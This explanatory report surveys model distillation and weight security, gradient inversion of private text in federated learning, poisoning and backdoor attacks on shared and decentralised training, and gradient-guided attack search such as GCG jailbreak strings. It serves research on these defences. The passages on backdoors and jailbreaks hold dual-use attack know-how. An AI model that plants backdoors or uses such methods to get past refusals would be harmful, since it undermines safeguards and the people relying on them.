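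Chinese officials had already answered the general charge in July, when US officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls the technique widely accepted in the industry. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said, also in July, that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

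The two sides agree that Chinese companies distil models, and disagree mainly about how much it has helped them. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The more than 300 Chinese documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation is common, but not how much it contributes.

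Both accounts seem partly true. If the exchanges Anthropic counted averaged 1,000 tokens, they came to about 16 billion tokens, or 0.15% of the 11 trillion that NIST cites for pretraining a very large model. That is too little to replace pretraining, so a Chinese developer still needs chips, data and skilled engineers. But it is a very large amount of data for fine-tuning, which has a large effect on how well a model programs or uses tools. Distillation could explain much of the recent progress in those skills.

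Benchmark scores don't show how much of a model's capability distillation can copy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in April that distilled copies fail to reproduce the full capabilities of the originals. DW later reported that Kimi K3 rivalled Fable 5 on key benchmarks and cost far less to use. A distilled model can match the original on popular tests and still be worse at unusual tasks, and a strong score may also come from the rest of its training. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the companies that hold the data could do.

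### Guarding the file

Access control reduces the number of people and programs that can read the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company can't keep weights secure unless it cuts the number of authorised people to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests a sensible compromise in which most researchers run or fine-tune a model through software that never gives them the raw file. The leaks of LLaMA and Mistral's model show that developers also have to be careful about whom they send copies to.

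Encryption protects weights while they are stored or sent, but a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing removes much of this exposure by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware, which even the machine's administrator can't read. The hardware must also prove which program it is running before a separate server releases the decryption key, so an intruder who swaps in a program that copies the weights wouldn't get the key. The technique wouldn't help if the approved program had a flaw that leaked the weights. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it too immature for production use.

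Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft of the weights because the file is so large. A terabyte can leave a data centre in under two minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabytes a second. At one megabyte a second, it would take nearly 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

Limits on outbound data must still leave room for customers' answers. A service that produces a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out four megabytes a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need about three days to copy the weights. RAND reports a heated debate over these limits. Some experts call them extremely useful, while others call them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. They seem more valuable on storage and research machines, which rarely need to send out much data, than on the machines that answer the public. Anthropic included early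 limits of this kind in its May 2025 measures.

### Making distillation harder

None of those measures prevents distillation, because the distiller takes only what the service is designed to provide. Returning less detail helps a little. Many companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which deprives a student model of useful training examples. But Anthropic found that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

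Limiting each account's usage does little against a campaign spread over thousands of accounts. The exchanges Anthropic counted average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limit. They recommend that companies share information too, since distillers spread their requests over several providers.

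Monitoring has had some success. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. However, resellers quickly replace banned accounts and mix distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Closer monitoring also means inspecting more of what legitimate customers write.

The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less. This could work, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why. According to the agencies, distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

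Watermarks are meant to reveal copying after it happens. A developer can make tiny changes to each copy of its weights so that it can trace a leaked file to the original recipient. Mistral's chief executive said the copy that leaked in 2024 had a watermark, but the file was already public.

Another kind of watermark goes in the model's answers. The software secretly divides the vocabulary into two halves and slightly favours one. If ordinary text takes 50% of its tokens from the favoured half and watermarked text takes 60%, then 1,000 watermarked tokens include 600 from that half instead of about 500, a difference of more than six standard deviations. In 2024, Tom Sander and colleagues showed that a student model trained on watermarked answers picks up a trace of this preference. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the trace with high confidence even if only 5% of the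 training text was watermarked. In 2025, Leyi Pan and colleagues showed that a distiller can remove the trace by rewording the answers before training, or by correcting the student's probabilities when it runs.

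## Reading private text from shared gradients

Hospitals that train a model together through federated learning share gradients instead of patients' notes. This protects patients only if nobody can reconstruct the notes from the gradients. Researchers can now reconstruct text almost perfectly from the gradients of small batches, and in 2026 they began to recover exact sentences from gradients that combine several participants' data.

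### Why a gradient contains its data

Take a model with three weights, one for each word in a tiny vocabulary. Its input is a list of word counts, so (1, 0, 3) means that the first word appears once, the second not at all and the third three times. The model multiplies each count by the matching weight and adds the results. With the same squared-error loss as in the one-weight model, the gradient is the error multiplied by the input. If the output is 2 too low, the error is −2 and the gradient is

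−2 × (1, 0, 3) = (−2, 0, −6)

Anyone who sees this gradient can tell that the second word was absent, because its entry is zero. They can also tell that the third word appeared three times as often as the first, because the error multiplies every count by the same number. Many models also have a bias, a weight that they add to the output regardless of the input. The gradient for the bias is the error itself, here −2, so an observer can divide (−2, 0, −6) by −2 to get the exact input.

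Training software usually averages the gradients of several examples, which makes each example harder to recover. Suppose a second example has input (0, 2, 1) and error 1, so its gradient is (0, 2, 1). The two gradients add up to (−2, 2, −5), and their average is (−1, 1, −2.5). The average no longer has a zero entry, and many other pairs of examples would give the same result.

Real models blur the data much less than this, because each layer has many outputs and each output supplies another mixture of the same inputs. If the small model had a second output, with an error of 1 on both examples, that output's gradients would add up to (1, 2, 4). The mixtures (−2, 2, −5) and (1, 2, 4) define a plane in three-dimensional space that contains both private inputs, and almost all other points lie outside it. An observer can therefore rule out a guess such as (1, 1, 0), which is not in the plane.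 But with three examples and three outputs, the mixtures would normally span the whole space, and every guess would pass this test.

### Who sees which gradients

*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual setup, in which a central server sends the current weights to every participant. Each participant computes a gradient on a batch of its own text and sends it back. The server averages the gradients, updates the weights and sends them out again. Developers have considered this approach for phone keyboards and hospital records. In a common variant, FedAvg, participants take several training steps on their own data before reporting the overall change in their weights.

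The server sees each participant's gradient separately, and so does anyone who can read the traffic between the participants and the server. A participant sees only successive versions of the weights, but can work out the average gradient from those. Suppose three hospitals train the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.1, and the weight rises from 2 to 2.5. The average gradient must have been −5, so the three gradients add up to −15. A hospital that contributed −9 knows that the other two add up to −6. If there were only one other hospital, the same subtraction would reveal its gradient.

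Most studies assume an "honest-but-curious" attacker that follows the rules but analyses everything it receives. Gupta and colleagues note that a server willing to break the rules can alter the weights it sends out to make private text easier to recover from the returned gradients.

### Searching for text that fits the gradient

The earliest attacks guess the data and improve the guess. The attacker knows the model's weights, and so can calculate the gradient that any guessed text would produce. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, write the aim as finding guesses x̃ and ỹ that minimise

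‖ Σ g(x̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ) − Σ g(xᵢ, yᵢ) ‖²

Here g(x, y) is the gradient for an example with input x and correct answer y, and each sum runs over the batch. The attacker observes the sum on the right but doesn't know the private examples that produced it. The double bars and the square mean that the attacker subtracts one gradient from the other, squares every entry and adds up the squares. A total of zero means the guess would have produced exactly the observed gradient.

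This works well for images. The attacker starts with random pixels and repeatedly changes each one slightly to bring the resulting gradients closer to the shared ones. A picture is still recognisable even if every pixel is slightly wrong.

Words don't allow such small changes, because no token lies halfway between "positive" and "negative". An attacker also can't try every sentence, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sentences of ten tokens. Attackers therefore adjusted embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and then picked the token with the nearest embedding. A small numerical error could change one word into another. This approach also tended to find the right words in the wrong order, because the gradient depends more on a token's embedding than on its position.

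In 2019, Ligeng Zhu and colleagues used this kind of search to recover images, as well as part of the text used to train BERT, an early Google model for analysing text. For text, the search worked on only one sentence at a time. In 2022, Mislav Balunović and colleagues published LAMP, which alternates between the search and reordering the words, and uses another language model to favour fluent sentences. LAMP could recover a batch of four sentences.

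In many models, the embedding table has one row per token, and a row's gradient is zero if that token was not in the batch. FILM, an attack by Gupta and colleagues, uses these zeros to identify the tokens that were present, then uses the model under attack to arrange them into likely sentences. It recovered single sentences from batches of up to 128, and repeated attacks recovered about a third of the sentences in a batch of 16. FILM also benefits from memorisation, so it can become more effective as training goes on.

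Attackers had usually tested their methods without dropout, which randomly disables some neurons at each training step. Dropout improves training but also disturbs the gradient. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) presented GRAB, an attack that estimates which neurons were off while it searches for the text. GRAB recovered up to 92.9% of the private text from BERT-type models in standard tests. With dropout on and the embeddings frozen (left unchanged by training), it outperformed the best earlier attack by up to 48.5 percentage points. These are its best results, not averages, but they show that attacks can work without artificially convenient training conditions.

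### Exact recovery and its limit

Later in 2024, *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues) replaced most of the searching with the plane test from the small example. The test works only if a batch contains fewer tokens than the model's hidden dimension, the length of its hidden vector. In that case, the gradient of an early layer defines a flat region that contains the batch's tokens and practically nothing else.

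The attack is possible because language is made of discrete tokens from a finite vocabulary, so the attacker can test every token. This discreteness had held back earlier attacks. The next layer's gradient helps order the tokens that pass the test, since the representations there also depend on the preceding words.

DAGER recovered text much more accurately than LAMP. Both were scored with ROUGE-1, which compares the words in the recovered text with those in the original, regardless of order. With GPT-2 and a set of short sentences, LAMP scored 73.3% for single sentences and 8.9% for batches of eight. DAGER scored 100% in both cases. The table gives DAGER's scores on film reviews.

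| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 (hidden dimension 768) | Llama-2 7B (hidden dimension 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 32 | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.8% | 97.9% |
| 128 | 0.0% | 99.7% |

The attack on GPT-2 collapses between 32 and 64 reviews because the number of tokens approaches the hidden dimension. As in the small example, the region then fills the whole space and the test accepts everything. A larger model has a larger hidden dimension, so it leaks more text from the same batch.

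DAGER is also much weaker against models like BERT, in which each token's representation depends on the words both before and after it. The attacker can't build a sentence up from its beginning and has to test whole sentences, which quickly becomes impractical. On the same film reviews, DAGER's score for BERT fell from 100% for single reviews to 37.1% for batches of eight.

Petrov and colleagues also relaxed some of their assumptions. Under FedAvg, with ten passes over each participant's data before that participant reported back, DAGER still recovered 95.4% of the words from a batch of 16 reviews. When participants used LoRA, it recovered about 94–95%. That experiment used LoRA with an unusually large number of added weights. Many people train far fewer, which leaves less information in the gradient and should make the attack harder.

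### Larger batches and noisier gradients

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) presents an attack meant to recover text when a batch contains many long documents. The attack first produces a pool of candidate sentences, then looks for a small set whose gradients add up to roughly the observed gradient.

On batches of 16 long film reviews with GPT-J-6B, SOMP scored 76.4% and DAGER 31.6% on a measure that also takes word order into account. On short sentences, SOMP led by only about five points. DAGER remained very effective on single long reviews, so the main obstacle is the mixing of documents rather than their length. SOMP still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128 reviews. It also worked under FedAvg and in five languages, though less well in French and Italian as batches grew.

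*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of DAGER. DAGER's strict yes-or-no test rejects a correct token when small numerical errors push the token slightly outside the region. TIGER tolerates some error by looking for embeddings that lie as close to the region as possible across several layers.

The researchers tested it on Google's Gemma-3-4B by adding random noise to every entry of the gradient. The table gives word-overlap scores for 16-token passages.

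| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, one passage | TIGER, one passage | TIGER, eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 98.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0% | 97.4% | 83.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0% | 94.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.0% | 71.1% | 19.4% |

A score near 20% is weak evidence that an attack recovered any text, because common words such as "the" match by chance. In the same paper's tests on a different model, LAMP scored about 23% on batches of 16, with or without noise, while recovering almost nothing. TIGER therefore remains a serious threat to a participant who sends the gradient of a single short passage with modest noise, but a much smaller one when the gradient combines several passages.

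Kalikman and colleagues overstate their result when they describe these as the first successful reconstructions against differential privacy. They added noise but did not clip the gradients, and without clipping there is no formal privacy guarantee. They tested TIGER against noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.001, but found that noise hardly affected the fine-tuned model's accuracy until the standard deviation exceeded 0.01. A developer could probably add more noise than they tested without losing much accuracy.

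Storing gradients with fewer digits cannot replace adding noise as a defense. When the researchers used a 16-bit format, TIGER's score fell only from 99.1% to 94.5%. DAGER's fell to zero, although the DAGER paper had reported scores above 99% on Llama models at 16 bits. DAGER's failure may depend on the model or on how strictly the researchers set the test.

### How one participant can read the others' text

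In all the attacks so far, the attacker sees a gradient from one participant. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker only what an ordinary participant gets. The attacker compares successive versions of the weights, calculates the average gradient and subtracts its own contribution, which leaves a gradient that mixes together every other participant's text.

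The attack recovers the mixed text in stages. In the small example, the two gradients added up to (−2, 2, −5). An observer who has already recovered the first example can subtract its gradient, (−2, 0, −6), which leaves the second example's gradient, (0, 2, 1). Shrikanth and colleagues do the same with sentences. After recovering a few, they subtract those sentences' gradients and examine the remainder, which has fewer sentences mixed together.

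They also get past DAGER's limit by using a wider layer of the model. The number of different tokens matters more there than the total, because repeating a word takes up no extra room.

In the paper's main result, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences exactly, from a gradient that combined up to four times as many tokens as the model's hidden dimension. In a typical experiment, four participants each contributed 32 short film-review sentences to the training of Pythia-160M. The attack recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on its first pass and 49 more on seven later passes. It produced no sentences that the participants had not contributed.

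The researchers report that DAGER, FILM and SOMP recovered no exact sentences in any of their settings. That comparison makes the older attacks look worse than they are. DAGER can't recover the last token of a sentence in this kind of training, because the model predicts that token but never receives it as input. A sentence recovered perfectly except for its final full stop therefore counts as a failure.

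The attack becomes less effective as sentences get longer or more numerous. Most of the tests used sentences of at most 16 tokens, or about 12 words. On emails from Enron, the attack recovered everything at lengths of up to 48 tokens but did much worse at 96, where a third of the sentences it accepted were wrong. The paper's claim of "100% precision" therefore holds only for shorter text. With 512 sentences of up to eight tokens each, the recovery rate was 41–43%, and it approached zero in the largest combinations tested.

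Shrikanth and colleagues assume that participants train all of the model's weights and that the server simply averages their gradients. They relax some of these assumptions in the experiment with 128 sentences.

| Change to the training | Sentences recovered exactly, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Participants weighted by how much data they have | 101 |
| Gradients clipped | 100 |
| Server uses FedAdam instead of plain averaging | 0 |
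| Random noise added, at every level tested | 0 |

Varying the learning rate and the number of training steps each participant took also made no difference. FedAdam rescales each entry of the average gradient separately, which in the first round leaves little more than the entry's sign. That stopped this attack, but the researchers rightly warn that an attacker who accounted for the rescaling might still succeed.

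The choice of model matters even more. Each layer of a language model has one part that combines information across tokens and another that processes each token separately. The full attack needs a model that runs these two parts in parallel, as Pythia and GPT-J do. Many popular models, including Llama and Mistral, run them one after the other.

A reduced version of the attack works on such models, but poorly. On GPT-2, it recovered 38 of 2,208 sentences exactly across all the tests and accepted another 19 that were wrong. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32. Someone training a current open model with several partners is therefore at much less risk from this attack than the 80.2% figure suggests, although researchers may well extend it.

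### Freezing, pruning, noise and scrambled text

Freezing the embeddings removes the pattern of zeros in the gradient that reveals which tokens were present. Gupta and colleagues proposed this defence against FILM and found that it reduced accuracy only slightly if participants started from a publicly available pretrained model. It reduced accuracy more when they trained from scratch. Freezing is easy and worth doing, and it should also hinder the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which uses the same part of the gradient. But it doesn't stop GRAB, and DAGER and TIGER use gradients from other layers.

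Pruning sets many entries of the gradient to zero before a participant shares it. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside other defences in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*. Even removing 99% of the entries hardly changed DAGER's scores on Llama and GPT-2 models. This is surprising, because so much pruning ought to disturb the pattern DAGER relies on, and TIGER's developers found that a trace of noise was enough to defeat DAGER. The result needs replication, but no one should rely on pruning in the meantime.

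Older evidence also counts against pruning. Wu and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct private data from gradients, using similar data with the defence already applied. On small image classifiers, the attack worked despite pruning, noise and a method that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. It also outperformed earlier attacks on text.

Noise has the best theoretical support, because together with clipping it can provide differential privacy. It also completely stopped the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues. However, its effect on the trained model is hard to predict. In the 2026 comparison, the same amount of noise reduced one BERT model's accuracy on film-review sentences from 92% to 56%, hardly better than guessing, but reduced a larger BERT model's accuracy only from 91% to 88%. Developers therefore need to test the privacy and accuracy of their own model rather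 than copy a noise setting from a paper.

The new defence in that comparison, GHOST, comes from several of the researchers who built GRAB. It changes the text instead of the gradient. Before training, it replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding, choosing replacements that change the model's internal calculations as little as possible. The sentence "The compromise apparently ends six months of stalled negotiations" becomes "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions". Even if an attacker inverts the gradient perfectly, they recover only the second version.

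Feng and colleagues tested GHOST against five attacks, and the recovered text matched at most 8% of the original words. The paper's summary gives a figure of less than 2%, but its results for Llama 3 are higher. They also report that GHOST stayed effective against attackers who knew how it worked.

However, the word-overlap score may understate what leaks. In the example, a reader might infer "ends" from "concluded" and "stalled" from "discouraged", but neither pair raises the score. A hospital would want to know whether someone could still guess a diagnosis from the scrambled note.

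GHOST also reduces performance by more than the "minor degradation" the paper describes. The smaller BERT model's accuracy on film-review sentences fell from 92% to 82%, and the perplexity of Llama-2-13B trained on news rose from about 3.3 to 58.7. Other models lost much less performance, so GHOST may suit some uses, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does.

### Whether secure aggregation helps

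Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the total of the participants' gradients without seeing any individual gradient. Suppose the three hospitals' gradients are −9, −4 and −2. The hospitals arrange through encrypted messages to add random numbers that cancel out, such as 50, −20 and −30. The server receives 41, −24 and −32. It can't work out the individual gradients from these numbers, but they still add up to −15.

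This takes away the server's best source of information. DAGER recovers a batch almost perfectly when it comes from one participant, but combining many participants' gradients quickly pushes the token count past DAGER's limit. If 100 hospitals each contributed 16 notes of 500 tokens, the total would be 800,000 tokens, nearly 200 times the hidden dimension of Llama-2 7B. None of the attacks described here has recovered text from gradients covering close to that many tokens.

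Secure aggregation doesn't hide the total of the gradients, which can still leak private data. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers recovered images despite secure aggregation. Shrikanth and colleagues did not explicitly test it, but it should not affect their attack, because the attacking participant in their experiments never sees the others' individual gradients. With just two hospitals, secure aggregation offers no protection between them, since each can subtract its own gradient from the total.

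The protection therefore comes mostly from the size of the group. Organisers can set a minimum number of participants for every round and withhold the total if too few respond. They must also ensure that the participants are real, because a server that controls most of them can subtract their contributions and isolate a victim's. Gupta and colleagues add that cryptographic protection often slows training and needs special preparation.

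Secure aggregation works best with added noise. Because the server sees only the sum of the gradients, each participant can add less noise than it would need to protect its own data alone. The combined noise protects everyone. The model then loses less accuracy for the same level of privacy, as long as enough participants add their share honestly.

In the inversion experiments above, researchers played the attacker, mostly with public datasets such as film reviews and the Enron emails. The results show what a curious server or participant could recover, but not how often anyone has tried it on a working system. Such an attempt would be very hard to detect, because an honest-but-curious attacker needs only the messages it receives during normal training and can analyse them later on its own computers.

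## Corrupting shared training, and using gradients to search for attacks

A participant in joint training can send a false gradient as easily as a true one, and the false gradient changes the model that everyone receives. Attackers who take no part in training can also use gradients to search for small changes to a prompt or to the weights that have a large effect.

### One false update among ten

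Suppose ten workers train a one-weight model together, and a server averages the gradients they send. Nine honest workers send 1 and the tenth sends −19. The mean is −1, so the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the one the honest workers' data support. The attacker can set the mean to any value *m* by sending 10*m* − 9.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that if the server combines gradients using any fixed weighted average that includes every worker, one worker who knows what the others sent can set the result to any value.

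The median of the ten numbers is still 1, and would stay 1 even if the attacker sent −19 million. As long as most workers are honest, the median lies within the range of the honest values. Robust aggregation refers to methods that limit the effect of false updates.

A language model's gradient has billions of entries, and taking the median of each one separately can produce a gradient unlike any honest worker's. Blanchard and colleagues therefore proposed Krum, which compares whole gradients. For each gradient, Krum adds up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then keeps the gradient with the smallest total. With ten workers and one expected attacker, it uses the seven nearest neighbours. If the honest gradients are identical and the attacker's is at a distance of 20 from them, each honest worker's total is 0 and the attacker's is 7 × 20², or 2,800. The proof of Krum's resilience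 covers up to three attackers among ten workers.

Honest gradients vary in practice, so an attacker can still move the median. If the nine honest values run from 0.6 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1, their median is 1.0, and adding one very low false value lowers it to 0.95. The attacker can repeat this small shift every round.

### Backdoors through model replacement

Unlike crude sabotage, a backdoor need not make a model visibly worse. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) showed that one participant could plant a backdoor through what they called model replacement, which involves training a tampered copy of the shared model and enlarging its update enough to survive averaging.

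In a test on a next-word predictor with 80,000 simulated participants, an attacker who controlled eight of them, or 0.01%, could make the backdoor work half the time. An attacker who could only poison participants' data needed 400. In some tests, a single attacker chosen for one training round made the backdoor work every time immediately after that round.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) considers model replacement less realistic in working systems, partly because the attacker has to act when training is nearly finished. It adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest participants continue training. A server can limit the size of updates, which blocks the simplest form of the attack. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can train an update both to carry the backdoor and to look normal to a detector.

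### Malicious participants in fine-tuning

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The malicious participants trained on unsafe conversations and otherwise followed the rules. When they made up 20% of participants, the model's score from an automated safety judge fell from 75.8 to 20.8 out of 100. Its score for ordinary conversation did not fall, so a quality test would have missed the damage.

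The researchers then raised the malicious share to 30% and compared several ways of combining the updates.

| Malicious share | Method | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plain averaging | 75.8 |
| 30% | Plain averaging | 14.8 |
| 30% | Trimmed mean, which drops extreme values | 11.4 |
| 30% | Multi-Krum, which keeps several updates | 20.6 |
| 30% | Safe-FedLLM, weakest version | 66.0 |
| 30% | Safe-FedLLM, strongest version | 77.1 |

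The older rules look for updates that lie far from the rest, but honest participants' updates already differ a good deal here, and training on unsafe text does not necessarily produce an outlier. Safe-FedLLM instead identifies malicious updates with a small classifier, trained beforehand on updates labelled as honest or malicious.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, a 2025 paper, reports that a fast new combining rule nullified many existing poisoning attacks with little loss of accuracy. That may well hold for the attacks tested, but the results in the table are a reason to test any such rule on language models before relying on it.

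Safe-FedLLM requires the server to have examples of malicious updates in advance, and a new attack may not resemble them. The strongest version also requires each participant to train a second set of weights purely for inspection. A malicious participant could train that set on harmless data.

*Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (2024) concluded that a server can hardly tell malicious participants from honest ones by their updates. It proposed repairing the model afterwards by fine-tuning it on safe examples, which doesn't require identifying the malicious participants. This suits a model that has broadly stopped refusing harmful requests, but it is less dependable against a backdoor, since some backdoors survive clean training.

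The server can also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that uses gradient inversion to plant a backdoor without having the participants' data. Planting the backdoor was noticeably harder when participants trained only about 5% of the weights. Robust aggregation doesn't protect against this attack, because the server itself applies the defense.

### Honest data that look malicious

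Suppose the tenth worker in the example is a hospital that treats a rare disease, and −19 is the correct gradient for its patients' records. The server receives the same ten numbers as before, so the median still ignores the hospital, even though the others may have invited it because its patients are unusual.

Krum's guarantee assumes that honest workers draw their examples at random from the same data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this is false in federated learning, where participants join because their data differ. They also found that Krum could make their attack more effective. Krum keeps only one participant's update, so an attacker whose update it selects controls the whole step.

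The opposite mistake is also possible, because poisoned updates can look normal. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assumed that all ten participants were honest but had unknowingly collected some poisoned examples. The backdoor worked in 93% to nearly 100% of trials when 10% of the training data was poisoned, and in more than 70% when 2% was poisoned.

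Krum and one other defence kept the success rate near zero while fewer than half of the participants held poisoned data. Once more than half did, every defence tested failed, because the majority they relied on was now poisoned. The researchers call existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too sweeping, since two of them worked when poisoned participants were a minority.

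Judging an update by the behaviour it produces may be fairer than judging it by its distance from the other updates. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, on a network with no central server. Sixteen participants, whose data covered different subjects, each exchanged LoRA weights with three neighbours. One attacker planted a backdoor that made models refuse any request containing a trigger.

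The backdoor spread to participants that had never trained on a poisoned example. It worked 48–63% of the time on average among the attacker's neighbours, and reached 78% in the worst-affected honest model. Nothing looked wrong for the first twelve rounds.

The CHORUS defence has each participant query the model it receives. One test measures how readily the model copies a refusal shown to it as an example, which backdoored models do more often. Another looks for sentences the model seems to have memorised. If showing the model a sentence hardly raises the probability of it producing that sentence, it had probably already learned it. Participants who received the same weights then compare findings, so one can catch what another missed.

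CHORUS cut the backdoor's success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2%, and it wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest contributions. An older distance-based filter wrongly rejected 34–37%. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers' version of the older filter made each participant reject one of its three neighbours every round, which guaranteed a rate near a third. CHORUS also makes training take three to four times as long and needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood. It looks specifically for refusals, so a backdoor that leaks data or writes faulty code would need different tests.

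### Language models trained over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a large company that links its own distant data centres from a community that trains a model over the internet with no central control. Strangers can take part only in the community version.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest open run of this kind up to March 2026. The run trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Participants could join and leave freely if they had at least eight powerful graphics cards. The model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

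A system called Gauntlet checks participants' updates. A validator measures the model's loss on a small amount of text before and after applying an update, and gives higher scores to updates that lower the loss. Each participant has its own share of the training text. If a participant's update helps more on other text than on that share, the participant gets a negative score, because it may have copied someone else's work. The software also scales updates relative to their median size. In the ten-worker example, this would shrink −19 to −1 and give a mean of 0.8, so the weight would still move in the right direction.

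These checks are suited to catching participants who want a reward without doing the work. They are much weaker against backdoors, because an update can contain one and still lower the loss on ordinary text. The validator also can't test every update. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier Gauntlet run in which the system combined updates from the 15 best-scoring participants each round but could evaluate only five, so it accepted most of the updates based on their senders' past scores.

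Some projects split the model itself, so that each participant holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026) tested an attacker who controlled one of the two middle stages of a four-stage model with a billion weights. The attacker never saw the training text or the model's answers. After fine-tuning on financial conversations, the model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, while a model trained without the attack answered about 20%. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked about 60% of the time. The experiment covered only one small model, but the result matters because the attack barely affected the loss on ordinary data.

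*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places trusted machines between the stages. These compare each participant's numbers with a running average of earlier ones and exclude participants whose numbers repeatedly differ too much from it. The method worked in training runs with up to 4 billion weights and 176 workers. It assumes that the first and last stages are honest, and that everyone is honest during an initial period of training. Weak attacks sometimes got through, but the researchers argue that these do little harm to training. That is a good argument about sabotage, but it doesn't apply to backdoors, which can do great harm without disturbing training.

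Participants can corrupt shared training even when they exchange no gradients. In one form of reinforcement learning, they exchange written answers to practice problems, and each participant trains its own model on everyone's answers. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this setup with an attacker controlling a quarter of the participants. The software scored each answer mainly on whether the final result was right, so training reinforced everything in a correct answer, including an irrelevant phrase the attacker had added. Honest participants' models soon repeated the phrase in almost every answer. In another experiment, more than half of the programs that honest participants' models wrote loaded code from a source the attacker could control.

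The researchers tested two defences. One checks how probable an answer is under the receiver's own model, and the other asks a language model to judge the answer. Together they stopped every attack except one that taught models to write needlessly long answers, which are hard to distinguish from careful ones. A length limit would help against this attack.

Leading commercial models are not much exposed to this at present, because their developers don't accept updates from strangers. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, decentralised training is growing about twentyfold a year but is unlikely to match the computing power used to train leading models this decade.

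### Inspecting updates or hiding them

Nearly all the defences above need access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide. In the ten-worker example, the server would receive only the total, −10. It could calculate the mean but not the median, and it could not detect that a worker had sent −19. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this makes their attack easier, because nobody can trace a strange result to the participant who caused it.

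Covenant-72B largely avoids the conflict because it was trained mainly on public web text, so participants can publish their updates without exposing anyone's records. Hospitals can't do that, and if they used CHORUS, each would give its neighbours weights that those neighbours could search for memorised text.

One compromise is to limit the size of every update and add noise, as in differential privacy. Cryptographic proofs can enforce the size limit without revealing the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that limits and noise weakened their backdoor only partly, and also made the model less accurate. A size limit also can't stop many small malicious updates that all push the same way. For a few hospitals that know one another, carefully vetting who may join probably protects better than any of these methods.

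### Gradients as a guide to weak points

An attacker with white-box access can use gradients to search for text that makes a model misbehave. With a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million possible single-token changes, and testing them all would take about a million runs of the model. One gradient calculation roughly estimates the effects of all these changes at once. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and replacing one token with another is a larger change.

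In 2018, Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues used this idea in HotFlip, which found single-character replacements that would make a text classifier give the wrong answer. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied it to chatbots with GCG, which found strings of apparent nonsense that made models comply with requests they would normally refuse.

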